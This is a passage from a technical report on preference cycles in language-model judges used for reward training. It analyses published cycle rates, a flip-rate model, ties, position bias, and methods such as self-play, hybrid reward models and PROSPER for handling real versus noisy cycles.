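Liu, Zhang and colleagues found cycle rates of 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 on prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models and judges, with four responses per prompt. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on ten responses per problem. Its preference graphs contained cycles for 64% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 38% of the mathematics problems in MATH. Yu and colleagues report 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max.

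A judge of the same quality is more likely to produce a cycle among ten responses than among four, because ten responses contain 120 triples and four contain only four. These figures therefore don't show that GPT-5.2 is thirteen times as consistent as Qwen2.5-Max.

The Qwen2.5-Max figure also counts responses instead of prompts. When a verdict depends on the order in which two responses are shown, Yu and colleagues draw arrows in both directions. If this happens only between the first- and fourth-ranked of a question's seven responses, and all the other verdicts fit the ranking, the arrow from fourth to first puts four responses in a cyclic component. Much of the 68% may therefore come from position bias, with no cycle among the verdicts that stayed the same in both orders.

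Even for groups of three answers (triples), the violation rate depends on which groups are counted. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, gives violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. If one answer wins both of its comparisons, the remaining comparison can't complete a cycle, and the paper classes such cases as not testable. If the rates leave these cases out, as the label suggests, 15.3% of testable triples would be between 6% and 11% of all triples, depending on which cases were left out.

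### What independent errors predict

A simple model lets us compare cycle rates for different group sizes. Suppose the *n* responses have a true ranking, the judge never calls a tie, and random error reverses each verdict independently with probability *q*, the flip rate. Let *p* = 1 − *q*. The verdicts contain no cycle exactly when they fit some ranking, which need not be the true one. If a ranking disagrees with the true one on *m* of the *N* pairs, the chance that the verdicts match it is *p*^(*N* − *m*) *q*^*m*. Summing this over all *n*! rankings gives the chance of no cycle.

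The sum has a short form. Build a ranking by inserting the responses one at a time, from the truly best to the truly worst. The *k*th response can go last, which creates no disagreement, or one place higher, which creates one, and so on up to first place, which creates *k* − 1. This step multiplies the total by

$$p^{k-1} + p^{k-2}q + \dots + q^{k-1} = \frac{p^k - q^k}{p - q}$$

so the whole probability is

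$$P(\text{no cycle}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{p^k - q^k}{p - q}$$

The probability of no cycle is 1 − *pq* for three responses and (1 − *pq*)(1 − 2*pq*) for four. The table gives the resulting cycle rates.

| Flip rate | 3 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 19% | 30% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 34% | 52% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 14% | 65% | 84% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 25% | 88% | 98% |

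A simulation by Liu, Zhang and colleagues provides a check on the formula. With a flip rate of 10% and groups of eight to twelve, 94.7% of their graphs contained cycles. The formula gives an average of 95.7% for the same group sizes.

When errors are rare, the cycle rate is roughly *q*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2, where (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 is the number of pairs that are not neighbors in the true ranking. Reversing one of these pairs creates a cycle through the responses between them, while reversing two neighbors only swaps their places. There are three non-neighboring pairs among four responses and 36 among ten.

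Solving the formula for the flip rate gives the value that would produce each published cycle rate. Qwen2.5-Max is missing because its figure isn't a cycle rate.

| Judge | Responses | Cycle rate | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o on HumanEval | 10 | 64% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o on MATH | 10 | 38% | 1.3% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o have almost the same implied flip rate, despite cycle rates of 8.2% and 64%. With ten responses per prompt, GPT-5.2's flip rate would produce cycles on about 46% of prompts. The prompts and responses differed between the studies, so the last column doesn't rank the judges, but it shows how much of the apparent gap group size alone can explain. The flip rate estimates are also likely to be low. A prompt counts only once however many cycles it contains, so if some prompts are much harder to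 judge than others, the average flip rate is higher than the overall cycle rate implies.

### Testing the assumption of independence

In Gupta and Kumar, four judges compared the coherence of eight summaries for each of 30 documents. The paper reports both the share of triples that are cyclic and how many documents contain a cycle, so its results can be used to test the model. If errors are independent, each triple is cyclic with probability *pq*. The share of cyclic triples therefore gives a flip rate, which can be used to predict how many documents should contain a cycle.

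| Judge | Cyclic triples | Most in one document (of 56) | Documents with a cycle | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 2 | 33.3% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 4 | 46.7% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 8 | 50.0% | 38% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 17 | 50.0% | 60% |

Between a third and a half of the documents contain a cycle, but a developer who saw only the rate for triples might think these judges almost never contradict themselves. Gupta and Kumar recommend reporting both figures and how the cycles are distributed.

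They also argue that the cycles concentrate in a few difficult documents. Mistral-Small fits this, with 17 cyclic triples in a single document. A judge guessing at random would average 14, and eight responses can have at most 20. The other three judges don't fit as well. Their cycles were spread over more documents than independent errors would predict, and Llama never produced more than two cyclic triples in one document.

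A likely reason is that judges mostly confuse responses of similar quality. Reversing the verdict on two responses that are two places apart in the ranking creates one cyclic triple, while reversing the verdict on the first and eighth creates six. If the mistakes are mostly between close responses, the same number of cyclic triples will be spread over more documents. With only 30 documents, the gap between observed and predicted rates is uncertain, but results for other criteria fit this explanation. Llama's verdicts on fluency contained cycles for 66.7% of documents, and Gupta and Kumar note that nearly all the summaries were fluent, which left little difference for the judges to detect.

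### Errors that leave no cycle

A low cycle rate can't show that a judge is accurate. A judge that always prefers the longer response never contradicts itself, as long as no two responses have the same length, so its cycle rate is zero even if length has nothing to do with quality. The same is true of any judge that ranks responses by a fixed score.

With the most accurate of the judging prompts that Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared, Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 85.7% and a cycle rate of 6.7% on groups of four. That cycle rate implies a flip rate of about 2.3%, far below the judge's error rate of 14.3%. If its errors had been independent across pairs, about 34% of prompts would have contained a cycle.

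Besides independence, this comparison assumes that the judge is as accurate on the pairs the benchmark doesn't score as on those it does. In RewardBench 2, each prompt has one response marked as chosen and three marked as rejected. The accuracy figure covers only the three pairs that include the chosen response, but a cycle can include any of the six pairs. The benchmark doesn't rank the rejected responses, so the judge's error rate on the three pairs of rejected responses is unknown.

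A count that doesn't assume independence leads to a similar conclusion. Per 1,000 prompts, there are 3,000 measured comparisons, of which 429 count as errors, and 67 prompts have a cycle. When a rejected response beats the chosen one, that error can be part of a cycle only if the chosen response beats another response. Each prompt with a cycle therefore has at most two errors that are part of one, or 134 in total. At least 295 errors, more than two thirds, are not part of any cycle.

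Ties weaken this result because they can't complete a cycle, yet the published algorithm for accuracy counts them as errors (a caption in the same work describes this differently). In the cycle measurements, about 92% of pairs received a clear verdict. If the other 8% of Qwen3-32B's measured pairs were ties and all counted as errors, only 189 of its 429 errors would be wrong verdicts, and the count would imply only that at least 55 of those lie outside a cycle. Independent errors at this lower rate would still produce cycles on about 15% of prompts, more than twice the observed rate. Most of this judge's errors therefore probably left no cycle, but an unknown share of them may have been ties.

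Two kinds of wrong verdict can occur without creating a cycle. One is a swap between neighbors in the ranking. If single errors fell on pairs at random, half of them would be swaps of this kind in a group of four. The other is a consistent misjudgment. A judge that always gives a coherent ranking, and places the chosen response first on 57% of prompts and second on the rest, would also have an accuracy of 85.7%, with no cycles. Methods that look for cycles cannot correct these errors, because the verdicts already fit a ranking.

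The cycle rate reflects how repeatable a judge's verdicts are. Liu, Guo and colleagues asked judges for the same verdict ten times and measured how often each judge's answers matched its majority answer. Judges with more repeatable verdicts had fewer cycles on all three tasks. Agreement with people correlated more closely with whether a judge gave the same verdict when the two responses were swapped.

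### Ties and close pairs

Some researchers count contradictions that involve ties. *TrustJudge* (2025) treats a triple as inconsistent if A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C, or if A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. Neither pattern is a cycle, because the ranking A, B, C agrees with every verdict that isn't a tie.

This difference in definition can account for an entire published rate. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six small judges, including GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, on school reading texts and student essays. They showed the judges each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdict changed. True cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge on both sets of texts, but between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples had two ties and one clear verdict, as expected from a judge that can't detect small differences.

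Cycles may be more common in reinforcement learning than in this experiment, where the texts came from many writers and varied widely in quality. A policy's responses to a single prompt are often similar, and similar texts were harder to judge consistently in the experiment. On the reading texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs that people had rated furthest apart, but for only 66% of the pairs they had rated closest.

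Brocai and Becker also compared each judge's ranking with the human ranking. Gemma-3-4B's verdict stayed the same when the order changed on only 22% of the reading-text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Their rankings were almost equally good, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the human ranking. Across the twelve combinations of judge and text set, consistency on widely separated pairs correlated with ranking quality at 0.90. The share of inconsistent triples correlated with it at −0.61, which was not statistically significant in so small a sample.

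A developer choosing between judges should look first at their verdicts on pairs with a clear difference in quality, because contradictions among nearly equal responses are less informative about the overall ranking. Those contradictions matter more when the policy writes mostly similar responses.

### Prompts that trade accuracy for consistency

A judge's instructions affect both its accuracy and its cycle rate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report both for Qwen3-32B under four prompts, all of which asked for a verdict without reasoning.

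| Instructions to the judge | Cycle rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five weighted criteria; prefer a clear winner | 6.7% | 85.7% |
| No detailed criteria; prefer a clear winner | 6.3% | 84.2% |
| Four ordered criteria; tie only in exceptional cases | 5.7% | 82.0% |
| The same four criteria; tie whenever in doubt | 2.3% | 76.8% |

The more accurate prompts produced more cycles, with a correlation of 0.98 across the four prompts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues call this a dilemma between accuracy and consistency. Ties may be a simpler explanation, because the prompts in the last two rows are almost identical except for their advice about ties. The cautious version encourages the judge to call more ties, and each tie removes an arrow that could have completed a cycle. If ties count as errors, they also lower accuracy, even if the judge's other verdicts are just as reliable.

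The extra ties probably fell on the most doubtful pairs. Random ties would have had to remove about 30% of the arrows to reduce the cycle rate from 5.7% to 2.3%, but accuracy dropped by only 5.2 points. Many of the ties may have been between two rejected responses, where they could prevent cycles without affecting the accuracy figure.

A developer could reduce the cycle rate to zero by telling the judge to call every pair a tie, but the policy would then learn nothing. A comparison of prompts should therefore also report the tie rate and the accuracy on untied pairs. In the training runs with these four prompts, neither the cycle rate nor the accuracy reliably predicted how good the policy became.

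A judge that cautiously declares ties can appear more contradictory if the program draws each tie as arrows in both directions. When Yu and colleagues added a tie option to their prompt, the average share of Qwen2.5-Max's responses inside cyclic components rose from 68% to 77%, with increases on all five question sets.

### Asking the judge to reason aloud

Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict often makes its preferences less consistent. In 2024, Liu, Guo and colleagues tested ten models with and without reasoning on three tasks: judging the coherence of summaries, the relevance of documents and the order of events. They measured the share of five-item subsets in which the judge's preferences contained no cycle. Reasoning lowered this share in 29 of the 30 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. For DeepSeek-chat-v2 on summaries, the share fell from 93.1%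 to 79.4%, even though agreement with human verdicts rose from 72.7% to 74.9%. The researchers suggest that a judge that reasons about each pair separately may apply a different standard each time.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Reasoning raised the share of inconsistent triples from 2.2% to 2.6% for GPT-4o and from 21.8% to 23.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but also made the verdicts more accurate. Averaging the judge's possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one had a larger effect, reducing the rates to at most 0.7% for GPT-4o and 4.0% for Llama.

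Newer measurements mostly suggest that reasoning makes judges more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that removing the explanation made judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, consistency became 52% worse for Qwen3-30B but stayed stable or improved for DeepSeek-V3. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that small Qwen 3 models gave consistent verdicts in about 91% of bias tests when they reasoned first and about 85% when they didn't. Those tests checked whether irrelevant changes altered a verdict, so they don't directly measure cycles.

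The 2024 result is therefore a poor guide to current judges. A developer can easily test the effect of reasoning on the judge that will supply the rewards by running it on the same groups of responses with and without reasoning, treating ties the same way each time. With 500 prompts, a cycle rate near 5% has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is small enough to detect a change as large as those in the 2024 experiments but not one as small as GPT-4o's.

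## Deciding whether a cycle is noise or a real preference

A flip rate of 2% or 3% is enough to produce many of the published cycle rates, but random errors may not be the cause, because real preferences can also be cyclic. Deleting a mistaken verdict from a cycle brings the rewards closer to what the judge prefers, but if every verdict is sound, deletion replaces a real preference with a ranking the judge doesn't hold.

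### The case for noise

A judge that applies one standard should rank responses consistently, so a cycle means that at least one of its verdicts is wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, who developed Topological Consensus Rewards, therefore treat the judge as a measuring instrument. Systematic errors can leave a ranking consistent, but a random error does not repeat and can contradict the verdicts around it. On this view, a cycle helps locate the error, because chains of other verdicts support the correct verdicts in the cycle and contradict the wrong one.

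Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) model cycles as noise in the first version of their paper, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*. Their method, now called PGED, pools several judges' verdicts into a graph whose arrows represent preferences, then deletes arrows until no cycle remains. They assume that there is one true acyclic graph and that each judge reports a copy of it in which each arrow is reversed at random with probability below one half. Under these assumptions, they prove that the chance of losing part of the true graph falls exponentially as the number of judges grows.

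Deletion has also improved results. PGED averaged 56.05 over five benchmarks when it picked the best of ten responses, compared with 54.87 for the same pooled verdicts without deletion. Liu, Zhang and colleagues' policies scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, when trained with their method and 51.6 when trained on plain win rates. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) ranked 20 language models from pairwise verdicts in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, and the preference graphs with more short cycles gave rankings further from a public leaderboard.

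These results show that deletion can help more clearly than they show that noise caused the cycles. Four of PGED's five benchmarks consist of problems with right or wrong answers, where a real cycle in quality could hardly arise. Comparing with a leaderboard has the same limitation, because a leaderboard is a single ranking and any real cycle would count as an error. For code and mathematics, cycles are noise almost by definition, but developers mostly use pairwise judges for essays and advice, where this is an assumption. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one response may be more accurate and another more creative, and that their method may delete valid preferences where real cycles dominate.

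### Consistent rankings that produce a cycle

Suppose a judge compares three answers on accuracy, clarity and completeness, and ranks them consistently on each.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Completeness | C | A | B |

If the judge prefers whichever answer is better on more criteria, it picks A over B for accuracy and completeness, B over C for accuracy and clarity, and C over A for clarity and completeness. Each verdict is two criteria to one, and the judge would repeat all three however often someone asked. If the rows are people instead of criteria, this is the majority cycle from the start of the report, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

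The cycle depends on how the judge combines the criteria. If it awards three points for best, two for middle and one for worst, all three answers tie at six. If accuracy counts for 50%, clarity for 30% and completeness for 20%, the totals are 2.2 for A, 2.1 for B and 1.7 for C. A developer who knows how much each criterion matters can remove this cycle without deleting anything. That is harder when the rows are people, because the developer would then have to decide whose opinion counts for more.

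In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a language model's inconsistency comes from combining criteria. Qwen3-14B compared responses written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 100 prompts, each with its own checklist. It either gave one overall verdict based on the whole checklist or judged each item separately. Separate judging reduced the share of preference graphs with cycles, but cycles were still frequent in both conditions when there were enough responses per prompt.

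Combining criteria therefore seems to explain some of the cycles, but not all. The reduction in cycles may overstate the effect of combining criteria, because two responses can satisfy a single item equally well, and these ties remove arrows that could have formed cycles. The remaining cycles could be noise or come from items that cover several qualities at once. For example, "Is the explanation helpful?" could combine the same three criteria as the table.

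### How likely Condorcet cycles are

Three responses have six possible rankings. When Liu, Long and colleagues randomly drew the share of people holding each ranking, the majority preferences formed a cycle in about 6% of draws. If just three people each pick a ranking at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

The number of triples grows much faster than the number of responses. Eight responses contain 56 triples, so three people with random rankings would produce 3.1 cyclic triples on average. Triples that share no response are independent of one another, which gives a simple bound: with *n* responses, the chance of avoiding every cycle is at most (17/18) raised to the power *n*/3, rounded down. Liu, Long and colleagues prove a general version for three or more people:

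$$P(\text{cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants. The result assumes that each person has a strict ranking of all the responses, that people choose their rankings independently, and that every ranking is equally likely.

A second theorem drops the last assumption. Each response has a weight, and a person builds a ranking by picking a first choice with probability proportional to weight, then a second choice from those that remain, and so on. Cycles still become nearly certain as the number of responses grows, provided the weights stay between two fixed positive limits. The constants now depend on those limits and on the number of people.

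The theorem applies when the number of people is fixed and the number of responses grows. If a developer instead fixes a set of responses with different weights and adds people, the majority in every pair settles on the response with the higher weight, and the cycles disappear. Real people also share opinions, so their rankings aren't independent. Developers can't use the theorems to estimate how often cycles occur in a group of eight responses, but the theorems are a reason to expect real cycles when a dataset pools a few people's tastes over many responses of similar quality.

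### What deletion costs when the cycle is real

Suppose a cycle in which A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. A policy that writes only one of these responses always loses to the response that beats it, as a policy that writes only A loses to C. A policy that writes each response a third of the time does better in the worst case. Against A, it ties when it writes A, loses when it writes B, and wins when it writes C, so its win rate is one half if a tie counts as half a win. The same is true against B and C.

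Suppose a program deletes the verdict that C beats A. The remaining verdicts give the order A, B, C, with net wins of 1, 0 and −1 and group-relative advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training pushes the policy towards A and away from C, the only response that beats A. If the cycle came from three equal groups of people, two thirds of them prefer C to A, and those who rank the responses B, C, A would always receive their last choice, A. Without the deletion, training would have left the policy unchanged.

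Such an error hardly matters on one prompt. It does more damage if the same cycle recurs across many prompts, perhaps among brief, detailed and cautious answers, and the deletion rule keeps deleting the same preference.

A mixture also has a drawback because someone who asks a question once gets one answer, chosen at random from three, and may dislike it. The benefit is spread over a population or many requests. Developers who want the same answer every time have a reason to break the cycle even if it is real, though they should then choose where to break it instead of leaving the choice to an algorithm.

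### Nash learning and self-play

Google DeepMind introduced a method that looks for the best mixture directly, called Nash learning from human feedback. It replaces the reward with a game between two policies, each trying to write the response that the judge prefers. Liu, Long and colleagues give the objective, without the usual penalties for drifting from a reference model, as

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

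where *P*(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a response from policy π beats one from its opponent π′. The solution is the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent. In a symmetric game of this kind, that result is one half.

If no pair is exactly even, the solution is provably a single response only when that response beats every other by a majority. In one example with a three-way cycle and a fourth response that beats all three, the solution is always to write the fourth. A cycle among weaker responses then doesn't affect the final policy, but it would still distort the rewards in GRPO, which scores the whole group.

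Without the fourth response, the solution is a mixture, which can be uneven. The first response beats the second 51% of the time, the second beats the third 51%, and the third beats the first 54%. The best policy produces them one sixth, two thirds and one sixth of the time. The second response gets the largest share because it isn't in the most lopsided comparison, so an opponent can gain little against it. With random rankings of *n* responses from three people, the chance that one response beats all the others falls roughly as 1/√*n*, so the solution is usually a mixture when there are many responses.

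Self-play preference optimization, or SPPO, is a practical way to look for this solution. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe its update as follows:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

Each round shifts probability toward the responses that beat the current policy more often, and η sets the step size. Suppose the policy writes A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the three form the cycle above. Against this policy, A wins 55% of the time, B 35% and C 60%. C wins most often because it beats A, the policy's most common response. With η = 1, the probabilities become 52%, 26% and 22%.

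The program estimates each win probability by comparing a response with several samples from the same policy. This is essentially the win rate within a group, which many GRPO systems already compute. Win rates computed with the cycles left in can therefore discourage a policy from overusing one member of a real cycle, as long as the group reflects how often the policy produces each response. Deleting preferences first to break the cycle changes the win rates and removes this correction.

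The policy still tends to circle around the solution, much as Chen and colleagues found for repeated preference training. Huang, Li and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds converges, with an error that shrinks as 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. Developers usually deploy the policy from a single round, and the proof doesn't cover that policy.

### Models that can represent a cycle

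Self-play needs many comparisons, so developers often train a model to predict the judge's verdicts. A Bradley–Terry model can't represent a cycle. A network that reads both responses together can, but it needs a separate pass for every pair. The general preference model avoids that cost by giving each response a list of numbers, or vector, **v**. It predicts the log-odds that response *i* beats response *j* as

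$$s(i, j) = \mathbf{v}_i^{\top} W \mathbf{v}_j$$

where *W* is a matrix chosen so that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the result. In two dimensions, with vectors of length 1, the score can be the sine of the angle from one vector to the other. If A, B and C point in directions 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with a score of 0.87, or a probability of 70%.

The same picture cannot represent a fourth response that beats all three. Its vector would have to be less than half a turn from each of the others, in the same direction around the circle, which is impossible because the three vectors surround the circle. Adding dimensions can solve this case, but Huang, Li and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which no vector can represent a response that beats every member.

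Their hybrid reward-cyclic model, HRC, adds an ordinary reward *r* to the formula:

$$s(i, j) = \big(r_i - r_j\big) + \mathbf{v}_i^{\top} W \mathbf{v}_j$$

The first part can express any ranking, and the second can express cycles. In the two-dimensional example, the cyclic part never exceeds 1, so a fourth response with a reward 2 higher than the others beats each of them at least 73% of the time.

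To test this, Huang, Li and colleagues built artificial preferences from a dataset with four responses per prompt. One response beat the other three, which formed a cycle. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most five of the six pairs right. Both kinds of model first learned to identify the best response, which raised accuracy from 50% to about 75%, and then began to learn the cycle. HRC finished the first stage sooner and reached a higher final accuracy than a four-dimensional general preference model. A two-dimensional general preference model never learned the cycle.

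The gains on ordinary data were smaller. On RewardBench 2, HRC scored 57.63 with a 2-billion-parameter base model, compared with 55.93 for Bradley–Terry and 56.40 for the best general preference model. With an 8-billion-parameter base, the scores were 70.95, 70.10 and 70.08. Changing minor components moved HRC's average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points, about as much as its lead. The benchmark's labels also contain no cycles, so these scores aren't evidence that HRC learned real ones. HRC also didn't fully separate the ranking from the cyclic part. The vectors didn't average to zero as the theory requires, and Huang, Li and colleagues note that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking.

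They then trained policies with a version of self-play that changes the balance between the two parts from round to round:

$$s_t = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t}}\right) s_{\text{ranking}} + \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t}}\right) s_{\text{cyclic}}$$

With the smaller preference model, the policy won 46.8% of its Arena-Hard comparisons after three rounds, while ordinary self-play reached 40.9% with a Bradley–Terry model and 42.1% with a general preference model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, the best length-controlled win rate was 44.75%, 1.75 points above HRC with a fixed balance. For Gemma-2-9B-it, a stronger policy, that rate was 52.20%, compared with 48.79% with Bradley–Terry and 38.38% before training.

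These improvements are useful, but they are weaker evidence for the value of cycles than the method's name suggests. The experiments used λ = 1, so the cyclic part had a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. The best policies learned mostly from the ranking. A schedule that starts with a clear order and adds cycles later may help even if many of the cycles are noise.

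### Playing the game on several criteria

If cycles come from combining criteria, a developer might keep the criteria separate and play the game on all of them, but this breaks ordinary self-play. Self-play relies on the result being the same whether the policy or its opponent commits first, which is true with one criterion but not always with several. Suppose one criterion always favors X over Y and another always favors Y over X. If the opponent commits to a mixture first, the policy can copy it and win half the time on both criteria. If the policy commits first, even an equal mixture of X and Y may win only 25% of the time, because the opponent can always write X and the judge can then apply the first criterion.

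Zhang, Yu and colleagues handle this by maximizing the policy's result on its worst criterion against an opponent that must stay close to a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{w} \min_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle w(x), P(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x)\rangle + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

Here *P* is a list of win probabilities, one per criterion, and *w* decides how much each criterion counts for prompt *x*. The last term measures how far the opponent has moved from the reference, and a larger β keeps it closer. The penalty makes it possible to calculate the strongest opponent instead of training one. The algorithm, PROSPER, works in four steps:

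1. Sample responses from the policy and from the reference model, and have the judge compare them on every criterion.
2. Give more weight to reference responses that do well against the policy. With β = 0.2, a response that the policy beats 30% of the time counts 7.4 times as much as one it beats 70% of the time.
3. For each prompt, find the criterion on which the policy does worst against this weighted opponent.
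4. Score the policy's responses on that criterion, and adjust the policy so that its relative probabilities follow the differences in score.

The experiments used Qwen3-14B as the judge for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The main baseline, RLCF, scores responses separately on each checklist item and combines the scores using weights from another language model. GPT-5-mini judged the benchmarks below, where higher scores are better.

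| Training | Arena-Hard | With style control | AlpacaEval | With length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one overall verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

The comparison with a fixed opponent is the most relevant to cycles. If every response faces only the reference model, each gets a single win rate per criterion, and a ranking by win rate can't contain a cycle. Letting the opponent adapt added 0.6 to 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and about 4 on AlpacaEval. Some of that gain may come from concentrating on harder opponents, which could help even if there were no cycles. Judging the criteria separately added 4 to 5 points on Arena-Hard but had no clear effect on AlpacaEval. The scores have no error bars, so the smaller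 gaps may not be reliable.

PROSPER's average on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following fell from 72.55 to 71.70. The judge that supplied the training signal preferred PROSPER's responses to the original model's about three quarters of the time.

### Testing whether a cycle survives

A developer can find out which kind of cycle a judge produces by sampling cyclic prompts and having the judge compare each pair in the cycle several more times. Combining the votes should remove cycles caused by random errors and leave those that reflect a real preference.

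Qwen3-32B's cycle rate implied a flip rate of 2.3%. At that rate, if errors are independent, a majority of five votes is wrong about 0.012% of the time, because at least three votes must be wrong. A cycle that survives five votes on each pair is therefore very unlikely to be independent noise. The five votes should all be new, because the original verdicts formed a cycle and one of them is already suspect. If a wrong original verdict is counted among the five, only two of the four new votes have to be wrong for the error to survive, which raises the chance to 0.31%, about 26 times as high.

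This reasoning fails for near-ties. If the judge can barely tell two responses apart, its flip rate is close to one half and a majority vote is unreliable. At a flip rate of 45%, the majority of five votes is still wrong 41% of the time. Three equally good responses form a cycle in a quarter of cases, no matter how many votes the developer collects. The size of each majority is more informative than which response wins. The table compares three rules for accepting a cycle as real.

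| Votes required on each pair | Real cycle accepted, flip rate 2.3% | Three equal responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 99.96% | 25% |
| At least four of five | 98.5% | 1.3% |
| All five | 71% | 0.006% |

Requiring each preference in a cycle to win at least four of five new votes removes most near-ties and few real cycles. Testing a three-way cycle takes 15 votes, or 30 calls if each vote covers both orders of the pair. Testing 100 such cycles in both orders takes 3,000 calls, which is practical as a one-time check before choosing a training method, but probably not during every update.

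Judges do have many near-ties. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini about each of 29 pairs 50 times. The verdict differed from the majority 13.6% of the time on average, but this rate averaged 2.9% for 14 of the pairs and 23.6% for the other 15. At 23.6%, a majority of five votes would be wrong about 9% of the time. Yagubyan needed 11 votes for the majority to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability, and on the harder pairs even 50 weren't enough. Both judges are small, older models and the pairs were deliberately close, so current judges may do better. The study repeated separate pairs, so it measures how stable verdicts are but not how many cycles survive.

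Huang, Sun and Yang prove that if errors are independent, majority voting recovers the judge's underlying preferences, including any cycles, once the number of votes per pair passes a threshold. For eight responses, their formula puts this threshold at about 3.5 votes when the flip rate is 2.3%, 25 at 23.6% and more than 800 at 45%. These figures are rough because the theorem concerns large numbers of responses. They also warn against discarding cyclic graphs before voting, because each remaining graph is consistent with a ranking even if the true preferences form a cycle.

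A judge that reports its confidence can identify near-ties with less computation. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a judging model, JEV, on 27,367 pairs of statements in both orders. When JEV gave its choice a probability below 50%, swapping the order reversed the verdict 36.6% of the time. The reversal rate was 1.4% for probabilities between 70% and 85%, and zero to four decimal places above 95%. A cycle in which every verdict is confident is a better candidate for retesting than a cycle with a low-confidence one.

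Repetition alone can't separate a real preference from a repeatable bias. Position bias can reproduce the same cycle every time if the program never changes the order within each pair. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, with three to five repeats. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts, yet they chose the response in one position 69% and 63% of the time, respectively. Several judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, had almost no position bias, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 still leaned 8 to 9 points towards one position. The tests also used a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output and makes a repeated verdict close to a copy of the first. The votes in a cycle test should therefore use a higher temperature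 and both orders of each pair.

Rewording the judge's instructions also tests whether a cycle depends on their phrasing. When Yagubyan reworded them without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A cycle that appears under only one wording is therefore poor evidence of a real preference.

Huang, Sun and Yang tested four paraphrases of each of 80 questions, with GPT-5 as judge. They kept the graphs with the fewest short cycles and measured how far the resulting ranking of models was from the public leaderboard, on a scale where 0 is identical and 1 is reversed. The average distance was 0.056 for paraphrasing with this filter, 0.068 for paraphrasing without it, and 0.121 for repeated sampling of the original wording with the filter. Repeated sampling also did worse than a single pass, which gave 0.073. Averaging out noise shouldn't make the ranking worse, so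 the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of new wording. It still suggests that repeating one prompt can leave errors that a paraphrase would expose.

If a cycle remains after collecting new votes, trying both orders and changing the wording, the developer can ask about each criterion separately. If the rankings on every criterion are consistent but the overall verdicts still form a cycle, this points to the situation in the table of accuracy, clarity and completeness. For human judgements, the developer can similarly separate the verdicts by person. A cycle within one narrow criterion is harder to explain, but the judge may be changing its standard from pair to pair. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for the same cycle across many prompts, since random errors would be unlikely to keep favoring brief answers over detailed ones, detailed over cautious, and cautious over brief.

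## Choosing which judgements to delete

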